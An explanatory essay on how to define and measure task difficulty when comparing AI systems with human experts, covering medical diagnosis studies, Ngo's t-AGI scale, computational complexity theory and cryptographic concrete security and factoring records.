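# Measuring Task Difficulty to Compare AI Systems with Human Experts

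## What a threshold between AI and human experts must state

To compare AI systems with human experts, evaluators give both the same tasks, or tasks whose difficulty they have already measured, and record how often each succeeds, how fast and at what cost. Companies tend to announce the outcome in a short phrase such as "expert level" or "better than doctors". Such a phrase sets a threshold, but nobody can check whether a system has reached it until someone specifies the tasks, the experts, the time and money each side had, and how often the system must succeed.

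In 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presented the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that runs an existing language model as a simulated panel of doctors. The preprint behind the announcement, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program or the doctor chose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model held the case file and provided facts on request. MAI-DxO got 85.5% of the cases right, and 21 physicians got about 20%.

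Those physicians were all generalists, and according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the rules barred them from consulting search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that modern medical practice depends on these resources and that 21 generalists are too few to support a broad conclusion about doctors.

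In October 2026 Microsoft's researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Science*, and this time the doctors could look things up. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports scores of 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for the generalists on the 304 journal cases. On 325 emergency department cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. MAI-DxO therefore scored about 4.3 times as high as the doctors in the first study, 2.3 times as high on the same cases in the second, and 1.7 times as high on the emergency cases. Access to reference works probably explains much of the drop from 4.3 to 2.3, though the underlying AI models had also changed.

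None of these ratios shows whether MAI-DxO diagnoses at "expert level". Specialists and medical teams usually handle cases this hard, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the study did not include them. It is also unclear whether the accuracy comes mainly from MAI-DxO or from GPT-5, a general-purpose language model. With only a short prompt, GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the complex cases at an estimated $8,400 per case. The panel arrangement added about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000.

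### Problems, tasks and budgets

Several words need fixed meanings before anyone can write a better claim. A *problem* is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as "What is the shortest round trip that visits every address on a given list?" An *instance* is one of those inputs, such as the forty addresses on a parcel firm's list for Tuesday. A *task* is a concrete piece of work with instructions and a way of judging the result. "Plan Tuesday's round so that the van is back by noon" is a task because the manager can check when the van returns. Mathematicians prove theorems about problems, but evaluators test people and programs on tasks, and a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

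A *solver* is a person, team or program that attempts the task. Its *budget* is the time, computation, money, tools and number of attempts it may use. The *reference group* is the people evaluators compare a system with, defined by their field, skill and familiarity with the task. For example, dispatchers who have worked in the town for three years are one reference group and new recruits are another. A *threshold* is a stated level of performance under stated conditions.

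The medical studies barred doctors from using textbooks, which limited their resources, and left specialists out of the reference group. Neither choice appeared in the headline.

### Speed, scale and difficulty

"Surpassing experts" can mean that a system does the same work faster (speed), does more of it at once or matches a larger team (scale), or does work the experts cannot do (difficulty). Suppose a program translates a contract in ten seconds as well as a translator does in a day. The program is faster than she is, and a thousand copies of it would surpass her whole agency in scale. A publisher still wouldn't know from this whether the program could translate a poem she had given up on.

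The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about minds that far exceed human ones. His *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes his example of a brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain. Running at ten thousand times biological speed, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

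A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across very general fields. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* classes companies as strong examples of collective intelligence, but notes that Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any human group. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

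*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the everyday example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. According to the guide, the collective form looks more like a means of getting faster or better results than a separate way of being better. This is a good reason to keep Bostrom's categories separate from speed, scale and difficulty, because he sorted systems partly by how they are built, and a threshold has to concern results. MAI-DxO, for example, is built as a small collective, a panel of simulated doctors, but its headline result was that it solved more hard cases.

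Speed and scale also have different effects in practice. According to the guide, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps when the work can be split into parts, though even then they spend time talking to one another. However, a group's members may know different things, which gives the group an advantage over a single fast person.

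How much a bigger group helps is hard to measure, even in human science. In the discussion under the guide, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way scientists organise and spread their findings. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had to be more complicated than the last. The figure deserves little weight, because the counts came from the first commenter's own unpublished work and nobody in the thread could separate the two explanations. Still, a hundred experts clearly don't achieve a hundred times as much as one, so a claim that an AI system matches a team has to specify which team.

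A threshold based on work that experts cannot do must state a time limit for that work. A person with a pencil and enough centuries could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so in a strict sense people can do whatever computers can. Without a time limit, a claim that an AI system can do more difficult work than experts becomes a claim that it works faster.

### Ngo's t-AGI

Richard Ngo defines AGI using such a time limit in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Ngo thought it increasingly unhelpful to ask whether a system is or isn't AGI, and proposed a sliding scale. A *t-AGI*, in his terms, does better at most kinds of intellectual work than most experts would if they had time *t* for each task. His examples of *t* range from one second to one year.

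| Time *t* | Work at which the system would have to beat human experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia, recognising objects in pictures, judging grammar, guessing what happens when someone pushes a string |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, looking up facts, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, therapy, the rules of a new game, most white-collar tasks such as diagnosing patients or giving legal opinions |
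| 1 day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, new apps, scientific experiments, reviews of scientific papers |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, writing an operating system, making new scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take far longer than a year. The last row rests on Ngo's argument that people can almost always break such projects into pieces that don't require the full context. One reader disagreed, saying that mastering a field from scratch, as a surgeon does, is a task that takes more than a year. On that view, a system that could do every existing profession would still fall short of people if it could not learn a new one.

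The word "most" appears twice in the definition, and one reader took both uses to mean more than half. A system could then qualify by beating 51% of experts on 51% of tasks while failing badly at the rest. Another reader asked how to classify a system that performs at the one-second level on some tasks and the one-day level on others. Someone replied in the thread that the majority of tasks determines the system's *t*. The classification then depends on which tasks are included, so someone has to decide what counts as a cognitive task and how to draw a fair sample.

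Ngo compared AI with experts rather than laypeople because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. Beating "most humans" at chess means little when most humans barely play. He left the AI's computation out of the definition because a system that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. A reader suggested including the AI's power use and running time. Ngo preferred to count arithmetic operations, but he didn't think the matter was pressing. He may be right for a rough scale of progress, but a hospital that pays for each diagnosis has to include the cost.

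Ngo added a second number to describe systems that surpass any single person. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*, and by "superintelligence" he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. This test is stricter than the original because the system must beat even the best group, not just most experts. An evaluator could hire a team of five or fifty, but the test is impossible to run with eight billion people. One reader remarked that that many people cannot collaborate on a task for a year, and asked how anyone would measure the result.

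Ngo also attached forecasts to the scale. He judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs, and he guessed very roughly that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. He expected, too, that the first system to reach 100 times a given *t* would be far better than any human at tasks of length *t*. (The evaluation organisation METR now measures a related quantity, the time horizon: the human working time of tasks that an AI system completes with a stated probability.)

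In reply, Steven Byrnes doubted that time is the right measure of what is hard for an AI. His first objection was that timing an expert's answer leaves out the years spent learning to give it. The physicist Edward Witten can give one-second answers to string theory questions that were far beyond the AI of 2023, because he has spent decades building up his intuitions. Ngo answered that questions taken from one expert's private research make for an unfair comparison. If the real task is to spend a month on new research, his scale already treats it as a one-month task.

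Byrnes then compared two tasks that each take a person about a month. The first was summarising a 10,000-page book, which he expected AI to manage soon if it couldn't already. The second was original design work on a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He had done such work himself and had developed many new concepts that matched nothing on the internet. He thought language models would never do that without new algorithmic breakthroughs. He argued that the kind of work matters as well as how long it takes.

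Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he still expected it to master them closer together than someone without his framework would predict. He also disputed the example of summarising a book. He argued that AI may produce a passable summary early, since a slightly better summariser produces a slightly better summary. Beating what a median expert writes after a full month would take significantly longer, because the expert's summary would explore many connected ideas.

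He is right that a low standard of success can make a long task look easy, as with summaries. But his concession that AI may master two tasks of equal length years apart weakens his argument more. If so, *t* predicts difficulty for AI without defining it, and the label "1-month AGI" depends on how many book summaries and how many lidar designs are in the sample. How well human time predicts AI difficulty then has to be measured.

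### A template for claims

A testable claim can take this form: *system S with budget B succeeds with probability p on tasks drawn from D, against n experts of kind E with time t.* The parcel firm can specify each of these variables.

- **S** is the exact system: version 4 of a route-planning program, with the settings the firm uses.
- **B** is what the system may spend: two minutes on the office laptop, one attempt, no live traffic data.
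- **p** is the required success rate: nine rounds in ten.
- **D** is the pool of tasks and the way of sampling from it: weekday rounds picked at random from last year's records.
- **n** is the number of experts who work together on each round: one.
- **E** is the kind of expert: dispatchers with at least three years in that town. (Some definitions use a percentile of the profession instead.)
- **t** is the time the experts get: half an hour per round.

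The threshold must also define "succeeds." For instance, the program might succeed if the van can legally drive its route and the route is no longer than the dispatcher's. Under that rule, *p* is the rate at which the program matches or beats a person. If the rule is instead that every parcel arrives by noon, *p* is a plain success rate, and the dispatchers' own rate on the same rounds is the *human baseline*, the measured performance of the reference group. Either rule works, but a score under one is a poor guide to the score under the other.

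Changing just one of these variables can reverse the result. The program may beat one dispatcher but lose to three who divide the town between them, or win on ordinary weekdays but lose in December, when half the streets are closed. A claim about speed compares the time within *B* with *t* for work of equal quality. A claim about scale uses a larger *n* or compares how many rounds each side plans in a day. A claim about difficulty requires *D* to contain rounds that the dispatchers fail to plan within *t*, and it gets stronger if they still fail as *t* and *n* grow.

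In this form, the 2026 medical claim is roughly that MAI-DxO, running on a named language model and ordering tests at an estimated cost, reaches the right diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 published cases, while single generalists who may consult reference works reach it in 36.1%. The slogan "more than twice as accurate as general physicians" omits *t*. The template also has no letter for the experts' reference works, so a careful claim has to list their tools alongside their time. Replacing *E* with specialists, or raising *n* from one doctor to a hospital team, makes a new claim that the study did not test.

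## Hardness results: which problems complexity theory calls intractable

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require. In this field, one problem is harder than another if the work it requires grows faster as the inputs get larger. Alan Cobham, one of the field's founders, argued in 1965 that this growth is a property of the problem, not of any particular machine, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*. A scale that doesn't depend on the solver would be very useful for comparing human experts with AI systems if it covered the tasks evaluators give them.

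### Running time and input size

Mathematicians call the parcel firm's search for the shortest round trip the *travelling-salesman problem*, and usually state it with cities instead of addresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* trace it to the 19th century and mention uses in planning deliveries, making microchips and X-ray crystallography.

*Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) gives an instance of the traveling salesman problem with four cities. The distances are 10 between cities 1 and 2, 5 between 1 and 3, 9 between 1 and 4, 6 between 2 and 3, 9 between 2 and 4, and 3 between 3 and 4. The three different round trips have lengths of 27, 28 and 29. The shortest goes from city 1 to 2, 4, 3 and back to 1.

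An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure, such as a computer program. Under Garey and Johnson's definition, an algorithm solves a problem only if it produces a correct answer for every instance. A route planner that finds the shortest trip for 99 out of 100 lists of stops therefore doesn't solve the travelling-salesman problem, though a parcel firm might still find it useful.

Computer scientists measure the size of an instance by the length *n* of its written description. An algorithm's *worst-case* running time for each *n* is the largest number of steps it needs on any instance of that length, so a single hard list of cities can raise it. They then look at how this number grows with *n*, ignoring constant factors. An algorithm runs in O(*n*²) time if it takes at most a fixed multiple of *n*² steps for all large enough *n*. *Polynomial time* means O(*n*^*k*) for some fixed *k*. An algorithm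 that takes 2^*n* steps runs in *exponential time*, and adding 1 to *n* doubles its work.

The length of the input, *n*, must be distinguished from its value. Looking for a factor of a number *x* by dividing it by every smaller number takes about *x* divisions, so each extra decimal digit multiplies the work by ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts this with Euclid's method for deciding whether two numbers share a factor, which needs at most about five divisions per digit. Only Euclid's method remains usable when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

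### What faster machines can and cannot do

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs 2^50 steps finishes in about 13 days, and one that needs 2^60 steps takes about 36 years. Making the machine 1,000 times faster adds only about 10 to the size of input that a 2^*n* algorithm can handle in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024.

The next table gives the largest *n* each machine could finish in one day if the algorithm took exactly the number of steps shown.

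| Steps needed | A billion steps a second | A trillion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | about 9.3 million | about 294 million |
| *n*³ | about 44,000 | about 442,000 |
| 2^*n* | 46 | 56 |
| *n*² × 2^*n* | 35 | 45 |
| *n*! | 16 | 18 |

The last two rows correspond to algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, where *n* is the number of cities. The obvious method tries every order of visiting them, and there are up to *n*! (*n* factorial, or 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*). In 1962 Richard Bellman cut this to about *n*² × 2^*n* steps with dynamic programming, which finds the best routes through small groups of cities, stores them and builds longer routes from them. For a parcel firm's forty addresses, trying every order would take more than 10^31 years on the slower machine, while Bellman's method would take about 20 days. A better algorithm can therefore achieve far more than a faster computer,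 but Bellman's method is still exponential, and a few more addresses would again make the problem impractical to solve.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) compares the gap between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

### P, NP and reductions

Theorists usually work with yes-or-no questions. For the travelling salesman problem, they set a limit and ask whether some round trip is no longer than, say, 90 miles. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Deciding whether a number is prime belongs to P, although mathematicians proved this only in the early 2000s.

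The class *NP* contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a reasonably short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Someone who claims that a 90-mile round trip exists can show the route, and anyone can add up the distances. A "no" answer may have no such proof, because showing one long route doesn't rule out a shorter one. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", though people often assume it means "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP.

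To compare two problems, theorists use a *reduction*, a quick way to turn any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Suppose a tourist wants a round trip that visits each of twenty towns once and uses only direct roads between them. She can turn this into a travelling-salesman instance by setting the distance between two towns at 1 if a direct road joins them and 2 if none does, then asking whether a round trip of length 20 exists. The trip has twenty legs, so its length is 20 only if every leg follows a direct road. A fast algorithm for the travelling-salesman problem would therefore also answer the tourist's question quickly, so that problem is at least as hard as hers, apart from the short time needed to fill in the distances.

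A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. The yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete. Finding the shortest trip is NP-hard, but a proposed answer isn't easy to check, since checking it would require showing that no shorter trip exists.

The Cook–Levin theorem of the early 1970s established that NP-complete problems exist by showing that *satisfiability* is one. This is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each variable. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) describes how researchers soon showed that a wide range of other problems were NP-complete, since each proof needed only a single reduction from a known NP-complete problem. By 1979 Garey and Johnson could list more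 than 300. They imagine an employee who has failed to find a fast algorithm for his boss. He can't prove that none exists, but he can prove that all the famous experts are stuck on an equivalent problem, so replacing him with one of them wouldn't help.

### The assumption behind most hardness claims

Calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't depend on this assumption. If P = NP, every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, and the usual reason for calling these problems intractable disappears.

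In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel raised a form of the question by asking how quickly a machine could decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can try every string up to that length, but for a thousand symbols this would take longer than the stars will last. Gödel saw that if a method's running time grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², machines could replace mathematicians' reasoning on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

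Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume P ≠ NP, and he finds the assumption reasonable. If P and NP were equal, he argues, any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently could also be solved efficiently, as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Unlike this analogy, decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms for hundreds of equivalent problems are evidence that P ≠ NP, though not proof. Theorists have shown that several large families of proof techniques cannot settle the question.

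For some widely used problems, the evidence of hardness is even weaker. Much internet encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into prime factors. Yet Aaronson notes strong evidence that factoring is not NP-complete, so a fast factoring algorithm could exist even if P ≠ NP. People believe factoring is hard for ordinary computers mainly because they have searched for a fast method for so long without finding one.

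A few problems have been proved intractable without any unproven assumption, so they would remain intractable even if P turned out to equal NP. One of them concerns Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. In 1930 Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure that decides whether any statement in this language is true. When programmers tried it on early computers, it failed even on very simple statements. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that, for some constant *c* > 0 and all large enough *n*, every such procedure takes more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps on some statement of length *n*. As Dean and Naibo explain, the problem is decidable in principle but not in practice.

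### Why "tractable" means polynomial time

In 1965 Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed that a problem is feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The convention has survived partly because it doesn't depend much on the details of the machine. A modern computer can fetch any item from memory directly, while a Turing machine, the simple model on which the theory rests, has to move along a tape one cell at a time. But the Turing machine can simulate the computer with at most a cubic slowdown, so a polynomial algorithm on one is still polynomial on the other. Polynomial algorithms also combine well, since one that uses another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time.

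The more important reason is experience. When people can routinely solve a problem for all the inputs they care about, it is usually because someone has found a polynomial algorithm for it.

The obvious objection is that the definition puts no limit on exponents or constants. Algorithms that take *n*^1000 or 2^1000 × *n* steps both count as efficient, but each needs more than 10^301 steps for an input of length 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an exponential algorithm taking 2^(0.000001*n*) steps, which the definition classes as infeasible, would be faster than an *n*² algorithm on realistic inputs. For an input of a million symbols, the exponential algorithm takes 2 steps and the *n*² algorithm takes a trillion.

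Such cases are rare among the problems people study, though Aaronson regards the reason as an open question. Their rarity makes polynomial time a good rule of thumb for sorting problems, but it is still a poor predictor of how long a particular program will take. Which problems can be solved in polynomial time may also depend on the type of machine. A quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time using Shor's algorithm, but nobody knows how to do this on an ordinary computer.

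### Easy instances of hard problems

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so most instances of an NP-hard problem may still be easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists satisfiability among the NP-hard problems that known algorithms solve in polynomial time either on average or for a large class of practical instances. Satisfiability is also in P when every clause of the formula links at most two variables, a restricted version called 2-SAT. The travelling salesman problem has also proved easier than one would expect from the table. In 2006 a team including William Cook found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem, far too many points for Bellman's method.

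In the 1980s Leonid Levin founded the theory of *average-case complexity*, which measures how hard a problem's instances tend to be when they are drawn from a given probability distribution. Russell Impagliazzo later described five possible worlds, all consistent with what theorists could prove. In one of them, Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Aaronson reports that almost all theorists believe some NP problems are hard on average, which would rule out Heuristica. Modern cryptography depends on such problems, since a code that is only occasionally hard to break is useless. Random instances of the discrete logarithm problem, also used in cryptography, are known to be as hard as the worst ones. Nobody has proved the same for an NP-complete problem.

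An average-case result is only as informative as its distribution. Random city maps are easy to define, but real delivery rounds follow rivers, motorways and the habits of customers. Aaronson admits that it seems hard to say what "the types of instances that normally arise in practice" are. Evaluators meet the same difficulty when they choose *D*, the pool of tasks in a testable claim. (For some random puzzles, difficulty peaks sharply at a particular density of constraints, so even the average can hide a great deal.)

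*Smoothed analysis*, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, combines worst-case and average-case analysis. It adds small random errors to the numbers in an instance, calculates the algorithm's expected running time, and takes the worst result over all possible starting instances. Spielman and Teng applied this to the simplex method, a standard way of finding the most profitable plan under limits such as labour and materials. The method can take exponential time on specially built instances, but its smoothed running time is polynomial. This helps explain why it works so well on real data, which always contain some noise. However, the result concerns only one algorithm, and the problem that algorithm solves was already known to be in P.

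### Approximate answers and small parameters

Another way to deal with a hardness result is to accept an approximate solution. Suppose a town wants to install as few cameras as possible at its junctions so that every street has a camera at one end or the other. This is the vertex cover problem, and finding the minimum is NP-hard. However, the town can guarantee using at most twice the minimum if it repeatedly picks a street with no camera at either end and puts cameras at both ends, until every street is covered. No two of the picked streets share a junction, so any valid arrangement needs a separate camera for each of them, and this method uses two.

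Even finding an approximate answer can be NP-hard. Suppose the tourist sets the distance between towns without a direct road at a million instead of 2. A trip that follows the roads still has length 20, but any other trip is longer than a million. She could then use an algorithm guaranteed to come within ten times the shortest length to find out whether a trip that follows the roads exists, so even this rough version of the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. The problem is easier to approximate with ordinary distances, because a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Polynomial-time algorithms can then guarantee a tour at most one and a half times the shortest length.

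Hardness may also depend on whether a particular feature of the input is small. *Parameterized complexity*, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed from the 1990s, studies this dependence. Suppose the town can afford only ten cameras and wants to know whether they are enough. Any unwatched street needs a camera at one of its two ends, so a planner can try each end in turn and repeat the process with the nine cameras left. After ten choices there are at most 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to check, however large the town is. The running time is exponential in the number of cameras but grows slowly with the number of streets, so the ten-camera case is practical to solve even though the general problem is NP-hard.

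### Single instances and finite sets

A hardness result does not show that any single instance is hard. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, then a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, and both finish immediately. The same holds for any finite set of instances, because a program can store the right answers in a lookup table. A table with 304 rows would score 100% on the 304 published cases used to test Microsoft's diagnostic program.

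Someone has to find the answers before they can go into the table, and the table may be extremely large. Aaronson argues that because people judge one another after exchanging a limited amount of information, a finite table could in principle hold a suitable reply to every possible conversation, though it wouldn't fit in the observable universe. He concludes that anyone who wants to show that a computer can't hold such a conversation has to argue about resources, since it is trivially possible in principle.

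A result about growth applies only once *n* is large enough, so it may give no information about even an input of length 10,000. Critics of complexity theory have long made this complaint. They are logically right, but in practice exponential growth often causes trouble at small input sizes, as programmers found when they implemented Presburger's decision procedure.

### Chess on boards of every size

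Chess is played on an 8-by-8 board, so it has finitely many positions and the lookup-table argument applies to it. To study how its difficulty grows, theorists use larger versions, with more pieces on an *n*-by-*n* board, and ask whether White can force a win from a given position. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (1981) that the time needed to answer this grows exponentially with *n*. Their theorem, like the one about Presburger arithmetic, doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

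The difficulty of chess on larger boards depends on how one enlarges the game. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the rule that allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. If a similar rule limits games on larger boards to a polynomial number of moves, a computer can search them with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved that this version requires exponential time.

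In a later article, Fraenkel used the game of nim to reject the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess, yet it has a very easy winning strategy. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below another, and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) already satisfy this, so the player to move will lose against correct play. Chess on larger and larger boards is hard because no such shortcut works for every position, and this had to be proved.

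Regan (2010), in *Can We Solve Chess One Day?*, distinguishes between playing great chess and playing perfect chess. The exponential lower bound concerns perfect play on ever larger boards. It does not limit how strong a player can be on the ordinary board, and it holds regardless of how well programs play against people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later programs became far stronger than any person. This did not require finding out whether White can force a win from the starting position, because a program can beat the best human player just by making fewer serious mistakes.

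The parcel firm's program and its dispatchers work on the same NP-hard problem, and either could plan the shorter round on a given day. Aaronson stresses that, as far as experience shows, the mathematical problems theorists call intractable are at least as hard for people as for computers. Whether hardness theorems limit how far AI can surpass experts is disputed. Complexity theory can rank problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, but it can't show where experts fall in that ranking. Placing the dispatchers would require measuring how many addresses they can handle in half an hour before their routes become noticeably worse, because that number can't be derived from a growth rate.

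## Bounded solvers: difficulty defined by time and success rate

A *bounded solver* has limited resources, like a dispatcher who has half an hour to handle as many addresses as possible. Some definitions of difficulty include such limits. They depend on whether any solver with given resources can succeed more than a given share of the time, rather than on whether an efficient algorithm exists. Cryptographers have developed this approach furthest because they have to decide how long a key must be so that nobody has the resources to break it.

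### Concrete security

Theorists traditionally call a cryptographic scheme secure if every polynomial-time attack has a negligible chance of success. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, objected that practitioners need numbers, such as how many cycles of computation a scheme can withstand. Under *concrete security*, the approach he developed with Phillip Rogaway, a problem is (*t*, *ε*)-hard if no algorithm running for time *t* succeeds with probability above *ε*.

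For example, the public key in RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can use the key to check a signature, but producing one is easy only for someone who knows the primes. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, measured the chance that a program running within time *t* can reverse the public-key operation for a random key and a random input. They counted the program's length towards *t*, so an attacker can't get round the limit with an enormous lookup table.

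They also measured how much security a reduction loses. In proofs of NP-hardness, a reduction only has to run in polynomial time, but in cryptography, a reduction that loses more security requires longer keys. The proof for their earlier signature scheme bounds an attacker's chance of forging a signature by her chance of breaking RSA, multiplied by the total number of signatures she sees and hashes (scrambled fingerprints of messages) she computes. If she sees 2^30 signatures, computes 2^60 hashes, and has at most a 2^−61 chance of breaking RSA, the proof guarantees only that her chance of forgery is at most about one half. The scheme would need a 3,447-bit key to match the guarantee that their newer scheme gives with 1,024 bits.

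A proof sets a lower limit on difficulty, and an attack sets an upper limit. Bellare's example is a method of tagging messages so that the recipient can detect forgeries. An attacker who has seen *q* tagged messages of *n* blocks each can forge another with probability at most *ε* + (3*q*²*n*² + 1)/2^*l*, where *l* is the cipher's block length and *ε* measures the weakness of the cipher itself. With 64-bit blocks and 16-block messages, the second term is about 1 in 24,000 after a million messages. It exceeds 1 after about 155 million, at which point the proof no longer guarantees anything. The attack Bellare cites needs about 4.3 billion messages, so the true breaking point lies between those two numbers. Tests of AI systems usually provide only the upper limit. If a system succeeds, the task is no harder than the system's budget, but a failure doesn't set a lower limit, because another program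 might have succeeded with the same budget.

### Bits of security

Cryptographers usually combine *t* and *ε* into one number. A scheme has *k bits of security* if breaking it is as hard as finding a random *k*-bit key by trying every possibility. Micciancio and Walter (2018) set out to make this intuition precise in *On the Bit Security of Cryptographic Primitives*. For search problems, Fischlin and Gkoumas (2025) give the usual rule in *Bit Security of Quantum Key Search*, which is that no attacker may exceed a success probability of *ε* in fewer than *ε* × 2^*k* steps.

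A computer that tests a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key. If it stops after one second, it has tried about 2^30 keys, and its chance of having found the right one is about one in a thousand, or 2^−10. Dividing the number of keys tried by the chance of success gives 2^40 for both attacks, so both correspond to a difficulty of 40 bits.

Time can be converted into success rate in a key search because trying twice as many keys doubles the chance of finding the right one. Few expert tasks work this way. A student who solves half of a set of geometry problems in an hour may solve no more of them in ten hours. Comparisons with experts therefore have to keep time and success rate separate. METR's time horizon does this, though its time is how long a task takes a person, not how long it takes the AI system.

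Yes-or-no problems need a further adjustment, because random guessing gets half of them right. Cryptographers have proposed several rival definitions for this case. One requires the attacker to do better than a "dummy" that makes the best guess it can without using any information it receives. Fischlin and Gkoumas extend this definition to quantum computers.

### How factoring records calibrate the estimates

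Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so estimates of RSA's strength rely on the fastest known method, the number field sieve. Factoring a number *N* this way takes roughly *C* × e^(1.923 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)) steps. The theory doesn't give the constant *C*, so someone has to factor a large number and record how long it takes.

In 1991 cryptographers published a list of challenge numbers for this purpose. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a French and American team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit (829-bit) number, in about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). By the formula, a 1,024-bit number needs about 200 times as much work, or 540,000 core-years, which is within the range of 500,000 to 1,000,000 given in Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). For the 2,048-bit keys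 in common use, the same calculation gives about 600 trillion core-years, though this extrapolates far beyond anything tested.

The constant also changes as hardware and software improve. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the computation at about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor, or roughly $414,000. Lu used the known algorithm, but AI coding agents helped him adapt the software to graphics processors, which he estimates made the main stage about ten times cheaper. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,”* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer factored an 896-bit number in the same month with help from the company's Claude model.

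A new kind of attack can change the estimates much more. Also in September 2026, researchers from UC San Diego and the French institute Inria showed how to forge some RSA signatures without factoring anything. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies the secret key to any number she submits. Most uses of RSA don't offer this, because they first add fixed or random data to the message, called padding. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives these estimates of the work required:

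| Key length | Steps by factoring | Steps by the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4,096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 |

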